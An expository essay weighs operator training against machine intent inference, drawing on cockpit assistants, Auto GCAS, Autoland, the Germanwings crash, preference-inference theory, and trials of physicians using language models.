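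HARVIS needs to infer very little about the pilot's goal. It compares speed, descent path and aircraft configuration with limits drawn from expert pilots, on the assumption that everyone wants a stable approach. That assumption is safe near a runway. HARVIS's success suggests that a machine can sometimes help with only the procedure's goal built in, especially where pilots have little reason to want something else.

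A second version of HARVIS, which suggests new routes after bad weather or equipment failures, has to balance more goals. A pilot may care about fuel, runway length, maintenance or a sick passenger. The assistant had data on all of these, but the pilots still had to decide which ones mattered. Some pilots said that it showed too much information and increased their workload.

The most ambitious safety estimate comes from A-PiMod. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* puts the reduction in fatal accidents at 43 per cent, from 4.0 to 2.2 per ten million flights. The researchers asked for structured feedback on how much the concept would change the causes of accidents, then entered the answers into a risk model to produce this estimate. It applies to the complete concept, including risk assessment and new displays, and not to the software that 13 pilots tried in two rounds of evaluation. The tests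 also excluded automation failures. The estimate may help engineers decide what to develop, but it is not independent evidence that inferring goals prevents accidents.

### From the first flights to the trials of 2025

Some software assistants have flown in real aircraft. Researchers in Munich worked with the manufacturer Dornier on CASSY, which inferred what pilots intended and warned them when their actions did not fit the situation. Onken (1999), in *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*, reports successful flight tests on ATTAS, a German Aerospace Center (DLR) research aircraft. A document from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, also accepted that the tests had demonstrated CASSY's feasibility, subject to conditions. The flights showed that such software could run in a cockpit, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it correctly inferred the pilot's intentions,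 because neither account gives an error rate.

CAMA, CASSY's military successor, classified each departure from the pilot's expected behaviour as an error or a deliberate change. It warned the pilot of an error, but changed its own plan to match a new intention. A wrong classification could produce an annoying warning, or lead CAMA to change its plan to fit a mistake without warning the pilot.

*Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes simulator trials in which ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew a full mission three times with CAMA. The pilots needed little time to learn the system and thought it increased safety, efficiency and their chances of survival. CAMA then flew on ATTAS in March 2000. The paper reports the pilots' opinions in detail, but not how often CAMA mistook an error for an intention or the reverse.

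Newer assistants often estimate the pilot's condition instead of the pilot's goal. AdaptiveCoPilot, for example, estimated workload from blood flow in the brain and used a large language model to adjust its guidance during preparations for a flight. Causse and colleagues report that eight licensed pilots completed their tasks faster with it in a virtual cockpit. However, a machine may correctly detect that a pilot is overloaded without identifying what the pilot is trying to do.

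The European project DARWIN also focuses on the pilot's condition. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes four flights by four test pilots in a light aircraft in Italy in May 2025. The pilots acted out drowsiness, incapacitation and a passenger's medical emergency. The assistant issued alerts, offered to take over tasks from a drowsy pilot, and started an automatic landing procedure for an incapacitated one. DLR judged the trials a success but gave no figures for detection, false alarms or workload. Trials with acted emergencies can show that the parts work together, but not whether the assistant would recognise a pilot who was gradually tiring on an ordinary flight.

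JARVIS, another European project, may provide better evidence. In a simulator study from 29 September to 30 October 2025, DLR (2025) tested 21 commercial pilots in three situations, each with and without an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. During taxi and takeoff, the assistant followed the pilots' conversations with air traffic control, much as the AgendaManager had. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, decisions, workload and trust. In November 2025 they were still evaluating the data.

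In two other DLR studies that year, the machine showed pilots its assessment of the work. One tested a display of pending tasks and whether the pilot or the assistant should do each. According to DLR (2025), the first results from 19 commercial pilots suggested that the display could support their work. DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) reports that an assistant helped 14 pilots choose an alternative airport, and 11 said that it sped up their decision. Its designers had asked pilots beforehand which factors mattered to them, such as distance and runway length, so the machine did not have to infer these from behaviour. Both results are encouraging about acceptance, but pilots' reports of faster decisions do not show whether those decisions were good.

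### Remote robots and artificial teammates

Remote control of robots is a simpler setting for testing whether inferring goals improves performance. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell studied people who steered a robot towards an object while the robot estimated which object they wanted. The robot chose movements that would help across all the goals the person might still have, whereas a common approach is to predict one goal and then blend the person's commands with the robot's own movement towards it.

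People finished faster and gave fewer commands with this method than with the common one, but their opinions were mixed because some disliked giving up control for speed. The experiment suggests that a machine can sometimes help before it identifies the exact goal. If two objects are on the same side of a table, the arm must move that way to reach either one. In a cockpit, the same help might suit the start of both a go-around and an escape from windshear, but the machine would soon need to identify which maneuver it was.

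The search-and-rescue platform from 2026 poses a harder version of this problem, but its unfinished inference software cannot yet provide evidence either way.

In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues found a weakness in a computer program acting as a teammate that accuracy on single tasks would not reveal. They compared teams of three that operated a simulated drone. Two people navigated and took photographs. The pilot was the program in some teams, an ordinary participant in others, and a trained experimenter in the rest. The program could fly the drone and exchange typed messages with its teammates.

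Teams with the synthetic pilot did as well on the overall mission as those with an ordinary participant, but they processed targets less efficiently. Teams with the trained experimenter did better than both on the other measures. The synthetic pilot communicated, but it was poor at anticipating what its teammates needed and giving them information before they asked. A navigator who has to ask for every fact can still finish the job, but asking takes extra time and attention.

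Programs now use language far better than that one did, but the experiment is still a useful reminder to test whether a machine can predict what the sender of a message will need next. A machine can fail to do this even when it interprets the message correctly.

### Comparing inference with training

None of these aviation trials tested a goal-modelling machine against a better training programme. Researchers usually gave pilots the same preparation and then compared flights with and without the machine. This comparison can show that the machine adds something to existing training, but not whether spending the same time and money on instruction would have achieved more.

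Pilots also needed training to use the machines, so an associate is not a way to avoid training. The Army's pilots had about 25 hours of instruction, although much of this probably covered equipment that they used in both conditions. In the Delft experiment on varied training, half an hour of flying practice made a large difference to how pilots handled a new emergency. The two studies measured different things, so they cannot show which approach gives more benefit for the effort.

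Inference could also improve training. A-PiMod produced a tool that shows instructors an estimate of each pilot's workload and awareness during a simulator session. Funk and Braune suggested that the AgendaManager could point out a student's mistakes in managing tasks, during a flight or afterwards. False alarms would do less harm here than in the air, since an instructor has time to check whether the machine is right.

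Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) went further in *Human-Robot Cross-Training* by having both the person and the machine learn. Human teams sometimes train by swapping jobs so that each member understands what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah applied this to a task in which a person placed screws and a robot drilled them. Some people preferred to place all the screws first, while others wanted the robot to drill each one straight away.

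The person and the robot first practised their own jobs in a virtual environment and then swapped roles. The robot watched the person do its job and learned from this how they wanted the work done. The person saw how the robot responded and could adjust to it. In a comparison group, people trained the robot by rewarding good actions and penalising bad ones, without swapping roles.

The experiment had 36 participants. After cross-training, the person and the robot spent 71 per cent more time working simultaneously than pairs in the comparison group, and the person spent 41 per cent less time idle. People also trusted the robot more and thought it performed better. Because both partners adapted, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the robot's better model of the person and how much from the person's better model of the robot.

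A pilot and an associate could train in a similar way. In a simulator, the pilot might take the associate's role and demonstrate when he or she wants a warning and when he or she prefers silence. But the screw task had only a few sensible sequences, and the person's preference stayed the same from practice to performance. A pilot's goal may change halfway down an approach, and an associate that had learned the pilot's habits well might be slow to detect the change.

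## What the machine should do when the operator or its own inference is wrong

A machine that infers its operator's goal will sometimes get it wrong. Operators also make mistakes, and a few want something that would kill other people. Designers have to decide in advance what the machine should do in these cases.

### Four things a machine could serve

Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill during a flight. The pilot decides to land at the nearest airport, A, but enters the code for airport B by mistake. The pilot does not know that A has just closed its only runway, which makes C the nearest open airport. The shortest route to C crosses an area that the military has closed for a firing exercise. A pilot who knew all this might still want to cross the closed area to save the passenger a few minutes.

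| What the machine serves | What it does |
|---|---|
| The pilot's command | Flies to B |
| The goal behind the command | Flies to A |
| The goal the pilot would have if well informed | Flies straight to C |
| A limit set by others | Flies to C by a longer route around the closed area |

A machine that only follows commands is the easiest to predict, but it carries out every mistaken command, as the autopilot did at Strasbourg. A machine that serves the goal behind the command can correct such mistakes if it infers that goal correctly. To serve the goal the pilot would have if well informed, it must also have the right facts and predict what the pilot would conclude from them. The pilot cannot easily check that prediction, because it concerns a goal the pilot does not have yet.

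A limit set by someone other than the pilot protects people who have no say in what the pilot does, such as anyone flying through the firing exercise. It applies whatever the pilot wants, so the machine does not have to infer the pilot's goals. However, the people who set the limit may not have foreseen the situation.

### A fighter that pulls itself out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is built on the assumption that a fighter pilot never wants to hit the ground. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to act, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an account published by the US Air Force. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

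Its designers gave it three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, practise air combat and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose comes last on the list. If the system kept interrupting legitimate flying, pilots would have good reason to switch it off.

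Shapiro describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The software pulled the aircraft out with less than four seconds left. The instructor could not tell at first whether the student had woken up in time, and learned what had happened from the cockpit recording. Once the student was unconscious, knowledge of modes could not have helped him. An associate system could not have inferred his goals from his use of the controls, because he was no longer choosing what to do.

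The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. High up, a steep dive could be an attack, an exercise or the result of a pilot passing out. Once only an immediate hard pull will clear the terrain, almost any conscious pilot who understood the danger would already be pulling, so the system is less likely to step in by mistake. An unnecessary recovery also does less harm at that point, since the pilot would have had to pull up anyway.

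The Air Force tested Auto GCAS on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, and began using it on F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved up to July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The totals probably differ because they were counted at different dates, and none is current. Around 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, a figure it had passed by July 2020.

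These numbers come from organisations that built or use the system, and counting a save means judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the system activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. The record is still much stronger evidence than pilots' opinions of an assistant in a simulator. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

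Knowing the operator's goal is not always enough. Pilots also want to avoid hitting other aircraft, and AFRL developed a version of the system to prevent such collisions. It worked in flight tests, but the laboratory had no suitable data link for the aircraft to share their positions.

### The landing that two conscious pilots left to the machine

Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft and land it when the pilot cannot. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot does not touch the controls for some time or if the cabin loses pressure. Low pressure is a reasonable trigger because pilots short of oxygen can become confused or pass out before they realise anything is wrong.

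It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes a flight from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the company that operated the aircraft, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed safely.

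On the way, the system broadcast a message that included the words "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. The company's chief executive said the pilots had decided to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

The system was wrong about the pilots' condition, but it did what they wanted. A safe landing at a suitable airport is a sensible goal whether the pilots are unconscious or overloaded. The machine does not need to determine which explanation is true when the same action suits every likely one.

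The error mattered more to people outside the aircraft. The controller described the King Air to another pilot as having no working radio, and closed the airport to other traffic. A pilot who had just taken off nearby heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. He heard only a couple of these calls, while the automatic messages continued.

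The company also blamed the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems for the pilots' decision. The pilots could either let the machine fly or take over completely. Woods and Sarter had criticised this kind of choice decades earlier. A button to signal that the pilots were conscious could have corrected the broadcasts without ending the automatic landing.

This account of the pilots' reasons comes from their employer. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the FAA opened an investigation. If the account is right, the crew judged that the machine's target was acceptable, kept monitoring the machine and stayed ready to intervene, as good training is meant to ensure.

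### When the pilot is the danger

Auto GCAS and Autoland are designed on the assumption that the pilot wants to survive. That assumption was false for the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015. When the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The Airbus A320 descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had planned the crash to kill himself. He had also selected 100 feet more than once on the previous flight that day, while alone in the cockpit.

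The autopilot followed the co-pilot's command exactly, and the command matched his goal, so the two were aligned by the definition used for operators and machines. More training in the autopilot's modes would have made no difference. A machine that inferred his goal perfectly, and whose only purpose was to help him reach it, would not have stopped him.

The other 149 people had a right to protection whatever the co-pilot wanted, so this case needed a limit set by someone other than him. He was mentally ill, and perhaps he would have wanted to land if he had been well, but the argument for stopping him does not depend on that.

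A limit was easy to state, since no ordinary flight over the Alps calls for a target of 100 feet above sea level. Deciding who may override it is much harder. A ground collision avoidance system with an override switch might have saved a confused crew, but the co-pilot could have turned it off. Removing the switch might have stopped him, but other crews would then be unable to override the system if it acted on a faulty sensor, as the software on the Boeing 737 MAX did.

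Suppose pilots deliberately crash one flight in 50 million, and a system nobody can switch off would prevent every one of those crashes. If faults in the system caused a crash more than once in 50 million flights, it would cause more crashes than it prevented. Engineers would need very high confidence in its sensors, map and software before they could justify removing the pilots' override.

They could instead require two people to switch it off. That would have stopped the co-pilot from doing it alone, but a pilot whose colleague had collapsed couldn't then correct a fault. The cockpit door shows how such a rule can fail. Airlines had strengthened their doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The designers expected the danger to come from the cabin, so they let a person inside refuse entry to anyone outside, and on this flight the lock kept the captain out.

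### Why behaviour cannot separate a mistake from a preference

Suppose that a pilot descending into the Alps always continues to the planned airport when the weather gets worse, instead of diverting. The pilot may value arriving on time, may value safety more but be bad at acting on it, or may have no preference and continue out of habit. In the table below, a higher number means that the pilot values the result more.

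| Explanation | Value of continuing | Value of diverting | How the pilot chooses | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers to arrive on time | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value | Continues |
| Prefers safety but chooses badly | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value | Continues |
| Has no preference | 0 | 0 | Always continues | Continues |

A helpful machine would look for a route through the weather if the pilot wanted to arrive on time, and would suggest a diversion if the pilot preferred safety. But it cannot infer from the pilot's choices which goal the pilot has. Observing more flights would not help, because all three explanations predict the same choice on every flight.

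Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

The machine observes only the person's behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

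The formula for go-around inference has the same weakness. In the earlier example, β was 1, the two actions had costs of 2 and 4, and the person was about 7.4 times as likely to choose the first. Reversing all the signs makes β −1 and the costs −2 and −4. The second action then has the lower cost, but a negative β means the person tends to choose the action with the higher cost, so the first is still about 7.4 times as likely. The two versions predict the same behaviour, even though the person's wishes are opposite in each.

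The machine cannot use Bayes' rule to choose between them either, because the rule changes the relative probability of two explanations only when one predicts the evidence better. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that builds on the proof, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, their relative probability stays at whatever the machine assumed at the start, however much it observes.

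Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward in such a program takes very little extra code, so the opposite explanation is about as simple.

Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves as observed, or that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. A realistic account of human error needs far more detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for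 this part of their conclusion but do not prove it. The comparison of program lengths also depends on using what they call a "reasonable" computer language.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. The two researchers call these "normative assumptions" and argue that designers have to build them into any machine that infers what people want.

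Existing systems contain such assumptions. OPAL, for example, treats error as the last explanation. Auto GCAS assumes that the pilot does not want to hit the ground, which is a safe assumption for almost every pilot but was false of the Germanwings co-pilot, and which did not come from the aircraft's data.

Asking people what they want helps, but their answers are also behaviour, so the machine still needs an assumption about how those answers relate to their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

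### Asking for the wrong thing because of a wrong idea of the machine

People can also state a poor goal because they misunderstand what the machine will do with it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, use the example of someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses the old, low-quality leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The person wanted good tea but did not think to say so.

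The person also explains how to make the tea: fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, which the person does not know. It therefore cannot follow the plan, but it can work out what the plan would have achieved if the person had been right about the robot. The person's real goal must include the stated goal, and must lie somewhere within this imagined result:

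stated goal ⊆ real goal ⊆ everything true at the end of the imagined plan

The symbol ⊆ means that what is on its right contains everything on its left. In this example, the imagined result includes tea, good leaves and a ladder that the robot has used. The robot has to find out which of these the person cares about.

Mechergui and Sreedharan have the machine ask about one specific fact at a time, such as whether the person would mind if it did not use the ladder, because a general question like "Are you sure you only want tea?" works poorly. The person left out the leaves because they were mistaken about what the robot would do. People also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention, such as that tea should be made with water, because they cannot imagine it made any other way.

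To choose its questions, the machine looks for facts that would explain why the person's plan was longer than necessary. Suppose the ladder plan has five steps and making tea from the old leaves would take two. If the person wants good leaves and believes the robot can reach them only by ladder, all five steps make sense. If the person only wants the tea to be hot, three steps are unexplained. With β set to 1, the method gives good leaves a weight of 1 and hot tea a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05. The machine combines these weights with what the robot can do, and asks first about the facts that would most help it decide whether it can meet the goal.

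The machine stops asking when it has a plan certain to satisfy the person, or when it finds it cannot do what the person wants. In the tea example, it needed 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and scheduling lifts. In each, they removed part of the goal and gave the simulated person a faulty idea of how the machine worked. In 13 of the problems, the machine found a satisfactory plan without asking anything, because it could achieve everything the person expected. In the worst case, it asked an average of about 29 questions, compared with 55 if it had asked about every possible fact. No real people took part, and the simulated person always answered correctly. The machine also had a complete description of the person's false beliefs, which it would rarely have in practice.

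This idea applies to the runway change that deletes altitude limits. The pilot enters the new runway believing the limits will stay. A computer that modeled this belief could ask, "Do you still need the altitude limits for this arrival?" It would be reasonable to ask the pilot one such question during a descent, but not 29. The airline could also prevent the misunderstanding by teaching pilots what the computer does. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method is most useful where that training has failed or nobody knew it was needed.

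### When the operator and the machine have different values

Better information does not settle every disagreement, because an operator and a machine can agree on the facts and still weigh the possible errors differently. Suppose a physician and a medical program both estimate that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of needing surgery. The physician thinks that failing to operate on a patient who needs it is four times as bad as an unnecessary operation, and so would operate at any probability above 20 per cent. The program's designers set that ratio at one and a half, so the program recommends surgery only above 40 per cent. The physician therefore wants to operate, while the program recommends waiting. The patient, who bears the pain and the risk, may weigh the two errors differently from both.

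Teaching the physician how the program works would explain the disagreement without removing it. A further test might remove it for this patient by moving the probability to 50 per cent, where both would favour operating, or to 10, where both would favour waiting. They would still disagree about the next patient whose probability fell in between. Any program that recommends an action depends on someone's values, so the physician needs to know whose they are and be able to change them.

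In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) studied how people respond to advice that serves a different goal. In this experiment at Arizona State University, 132 people, most recruited from a university, imagined being physicians who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, for the benefit to the clinic's relationship with its patients, and for the severity of the illness. Lee told participants to get as many points as possible, with at least 10 more for relationships than for profit. They would lose a tenth of the clinic's clients for every point they fell short of that margin.

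After making their choice, participants saw the point totals of a fictitious colleague, described as either a person or an automated system. They could keep their own selection or accept the colleague's without seeing which patients it contained. Half of the colleagues shared the goals Lee had set, and half prioritized the wrong kind of points.

| Colleague | Accepted the colleague's selection | Kept their own |
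|---|---|---|
| Shared the assigned goals | 39 | 27 |
| Had a different goal | 0 | 66 |

Nobody accepted a selection from a colleague with a different goal, but that selection also missed the target and would have brought a penalty. Participants may have rejected it because of the colleague's goal or simply because it was a worse answer. The result is therefore not strong evidence that people will refuse to hand decisions to a machine whose goals they do not share.

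Among participants whose colleague shared the assigned goals, 24 accepted a person's selection and 15 accepted an automated system's. Across the whole experiment, the difference between people and automation was not statistically significant. Participants often expected that they could discuss the reasons for a choice with a person, but rarely with a machine.

Even a colleague with the "right" goals often had goals that differed from the participant's. Lee found that 42 of the 132 participants adopted their own goals, and 38 of these put the sickest patients first. Some considered this a moral duty in any medical setting. These participants gave up about 7 of the 153 points available. A machine that assumed they wanted to maximize their score would have treated a deliberate choice as a mistake.

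The helicopter pilots in Delft were much less careful with advice that served a slightly different goal from theirs, and most followed it instead of taking a better route between two storms. Lee's participants had already made their own choice and could compare the totals directly. Perhaps people readily reject a machine with the wrong goal when they can see the difference, but easily miss the difference when the machine gives its answer first.

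### Asking, deferring, acting late and allowing an override

Each of the usual remedies depends on somebody being right.

| Remedy | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator | There is time, and the question is specific | The operator is unconscious, too busy, misinformed or dishonest |
| Defer to the operator | The operator knows more than the machine | The operator is mistaken, incapacitated or dangerous |
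| Act at the last moment | Nearly everyone would want the same result, and a late recovery is possible | The machine has to start early to succeed |
| Allow an override | The machine may have faulty information | The operator is the danger, or overrides a machine that is right |

Auto GCAS uses all four. It prompts the pilot, leaves the pilot in control for as long as it safely can, acts at the last moment, and has an override. It can wait that long because a fighter can recover very quickly.

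A system like Auto GCAS would have to act earlier on an airliner. Engineers generally design airliners to withstand about 2.5 g in a manoeuvre, half the force of an Auto GCAS recovery. At the same speed and dive angle, an airliner pulling 2.5 g would need two to three times as much height to level off. At that earlier point, there are still more innocent explanations for what the pilot is doing, so the system would interfere more often or save fewer aircraft.

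Physicians often have hours to decide on treatment, so a medical program can ask what the patient values and wait for an answer. Acting late makes little sense in medicine, because delay can harm the patient. The program should usually defer to the physician, who can examine the patient and may have a good reason to disagree. But if the physician is about to order a fatal dose by mistake, the hospital may want the program to block the order until a second person confirms it.

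Deferring to the operator is safer if the machine first warns of a possible error. A computer could alert a pilot that the selected descent rate does not fit the approach, then accept the rate if the pilot confirms it. This would catch many slips without reducing the pilot's authority. It would not help a pilot who confirmed every warning out of habit, and it would have delayed the Germanwings co-pilot by only a few seconds.

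An override also depends on the operator's ability to use it. The Colorado pilots had time to watch Autoland and knew that they could take over. A pilot who first uses a system in an emergency may fight it when it is right or trust it when it is wrong. Crews therefore need to practise with the machine both working and failing, and to learn what assumptions about them are built into it. A pilot who knows that Autoland treats a loss of cabin pressure as a sign of incapacity can tell the controller at once that the crew is awake.

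## Training users or inferring their intent with general-purpose AI systems

The Strasbourg crew discussed a 3.3-degree slope, but their autopilot could accept only a mode and a number. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond in ordinary language, could have processed the crew's briefing. Users can tell such a model their goal, ask what it plans to do and answer its questions. People now use these models for consequential work, including diagnosing patients and maintaining software. Some run as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

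Users can tell a general-purpose AI system what they want in ordinary language, which removes much of the guesswork that made intent inference hard in older cockpits. The choice between training people and improving machines remains, because people still leave things out, misjudge what a model can do and accept wrong answers. The model may also misinterpret a clear request or do more than its user allowed.

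### Physicians who learned to use a language model

The best evidence on training comes from medicine, where researchers have run randomised trials. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report on 58 licensed physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong, according to LUMS, Qazi's university.

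Each physician then had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. One group could consult the language model GPT-4o as well as the usual references, and the other had only the references. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with the model scored 71.4 per cent on average and those without it 42.6 per cent. The two groups took about the same time.

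That is a large gain from having the model, but the trial cannot show how much the course contributed, because both groups took it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with 50 physicians, found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The course may explain why Qazi's physicians gained more, but they also started from a much lower score, so they had more room to improve, and the two trials differed in their models and in the physicians' backgrounds.

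Nobody knows why the physicians in the earlier trial gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed but did not test. The physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Training physicians might help with all of these problems, as might changing the AI system. *From Tool to Teammate* took the second approach, giving GPT-4 standing instructions to collaborate with clinicians on their reasoning.

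In Qazi's trial, too, the model alone outscored the physicians who used it, by 11.5 percentage points. Yet physicians outperformed the model in 31 per cent of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed. Physicians therefore need to learn when to overrule the model, which is much harder to teach than how to write a prompt.

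In a further trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could read or ignore ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

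Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so this average probably understates the harm of a flawed recommendation. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the flawed ones lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

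The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented much of the damage or none of it. Twenty hours of training were not enough to make the physicians reliable at catching the errors. Helicopter pilots in the Delft experiment similarly followed a suggested route and missed a better one, but the physicians had taken a course on the weaknesses of the AI system advising them.

Inferring the physician's intent more accurately would not have helped either, because the request already made clear that the physician wanted the right diagnosis. The advice was wrong about the patient, much as the Patriot computer was wrong about the Tornado.

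*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which the researchers gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. For some physicians, the display also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

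So a change in the display can help people who have already had training. But the traffic light works only if the other models detect the error, and they may detect a planted mistake more easily than one that most models make.

Catching errors could also become harder as they become rarer. The Public's Radio reports that a newer OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians overall when researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested it on actual emergency department cases. A physician who sees a wrong recommendation once a month gets little practice in questioning the model's advice. In 1983, Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants.

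A medical model's goals can also differ from its user's. In simulated cases, the AI system Mira ordered roughly twice as many tests as the doctors researchers compared it with, according to The Next Web. Extra tests can raise an accuracy score, but they cost money and may burden the patient. Teaching physicians to write better prompts cannot settle how many tests a diagnosis justifies. Jakob Kather, who helped develop Mira, compares it to an aircraft's autopilot and believes physicians will always have ultimate responsibility. If so, physicians may be in the position Olson described for pilots, responsible for a machine whose priorities someone else set.

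### What members of the public left out

Most people who ask a language model about their health have no medical training. In a randomised trial of 1,298 members of the public, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues found that the models did well on medical cases when tested alone, but people who used them did not. The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia (2026), they saw that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return.

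The participants' omissions do not make a strong case for training users, because a short course in using chatbots would not teach someone with a headache that a stiff neck matters. Physicians do not expect patients to know this, so they ask. Emergency dispatchers likewise ask callers set questions rather than relying on them to volunteer the important facts.

The study therefore gives more support to changing the machine than to training users, and specifically to having the machine ask about facts. It gives little support to more elaborate inference of goals, because the users obviously wanted to know what was wrong and what to do about it. Asking questions would not fix the other failure, since a model with a complete history can still give misleading advice. This is an untested judgment about causes, because the study did not compare trained users with untrained ones, or a model that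 asks questions with one that does not.

EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that Bean and colleagues favour remedies on the design side, namely human-centred design, clearer communication and rigorous testing with diverse users. They also found that neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do, so a developer who gave a model better questions to ask would need to try them on real people. The same caution applies to methods like Mechergui and Sreedharan's, which no real person has tried.

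### Instructions as evidence of what people want

OpenAI has adopted something close to intent inference as a general rule in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI argues that models which take more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI regards an instruction as usually the clearest signal of what someone wants, but it also counts earlier conversations, stored memories and other context as evidence.

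Suppose a hospital technician tells an AI agent to delete old log files because a server is almost full. Some of those files are the only record of who changed patients' prescriptions. An agent that followed the instruction literally would delete them. If it instead used the instruction as evidence of the technician's goal, it would conclude that the technician wants to free space without losing anything the hospital needs, and it would keep those files or ask about them.

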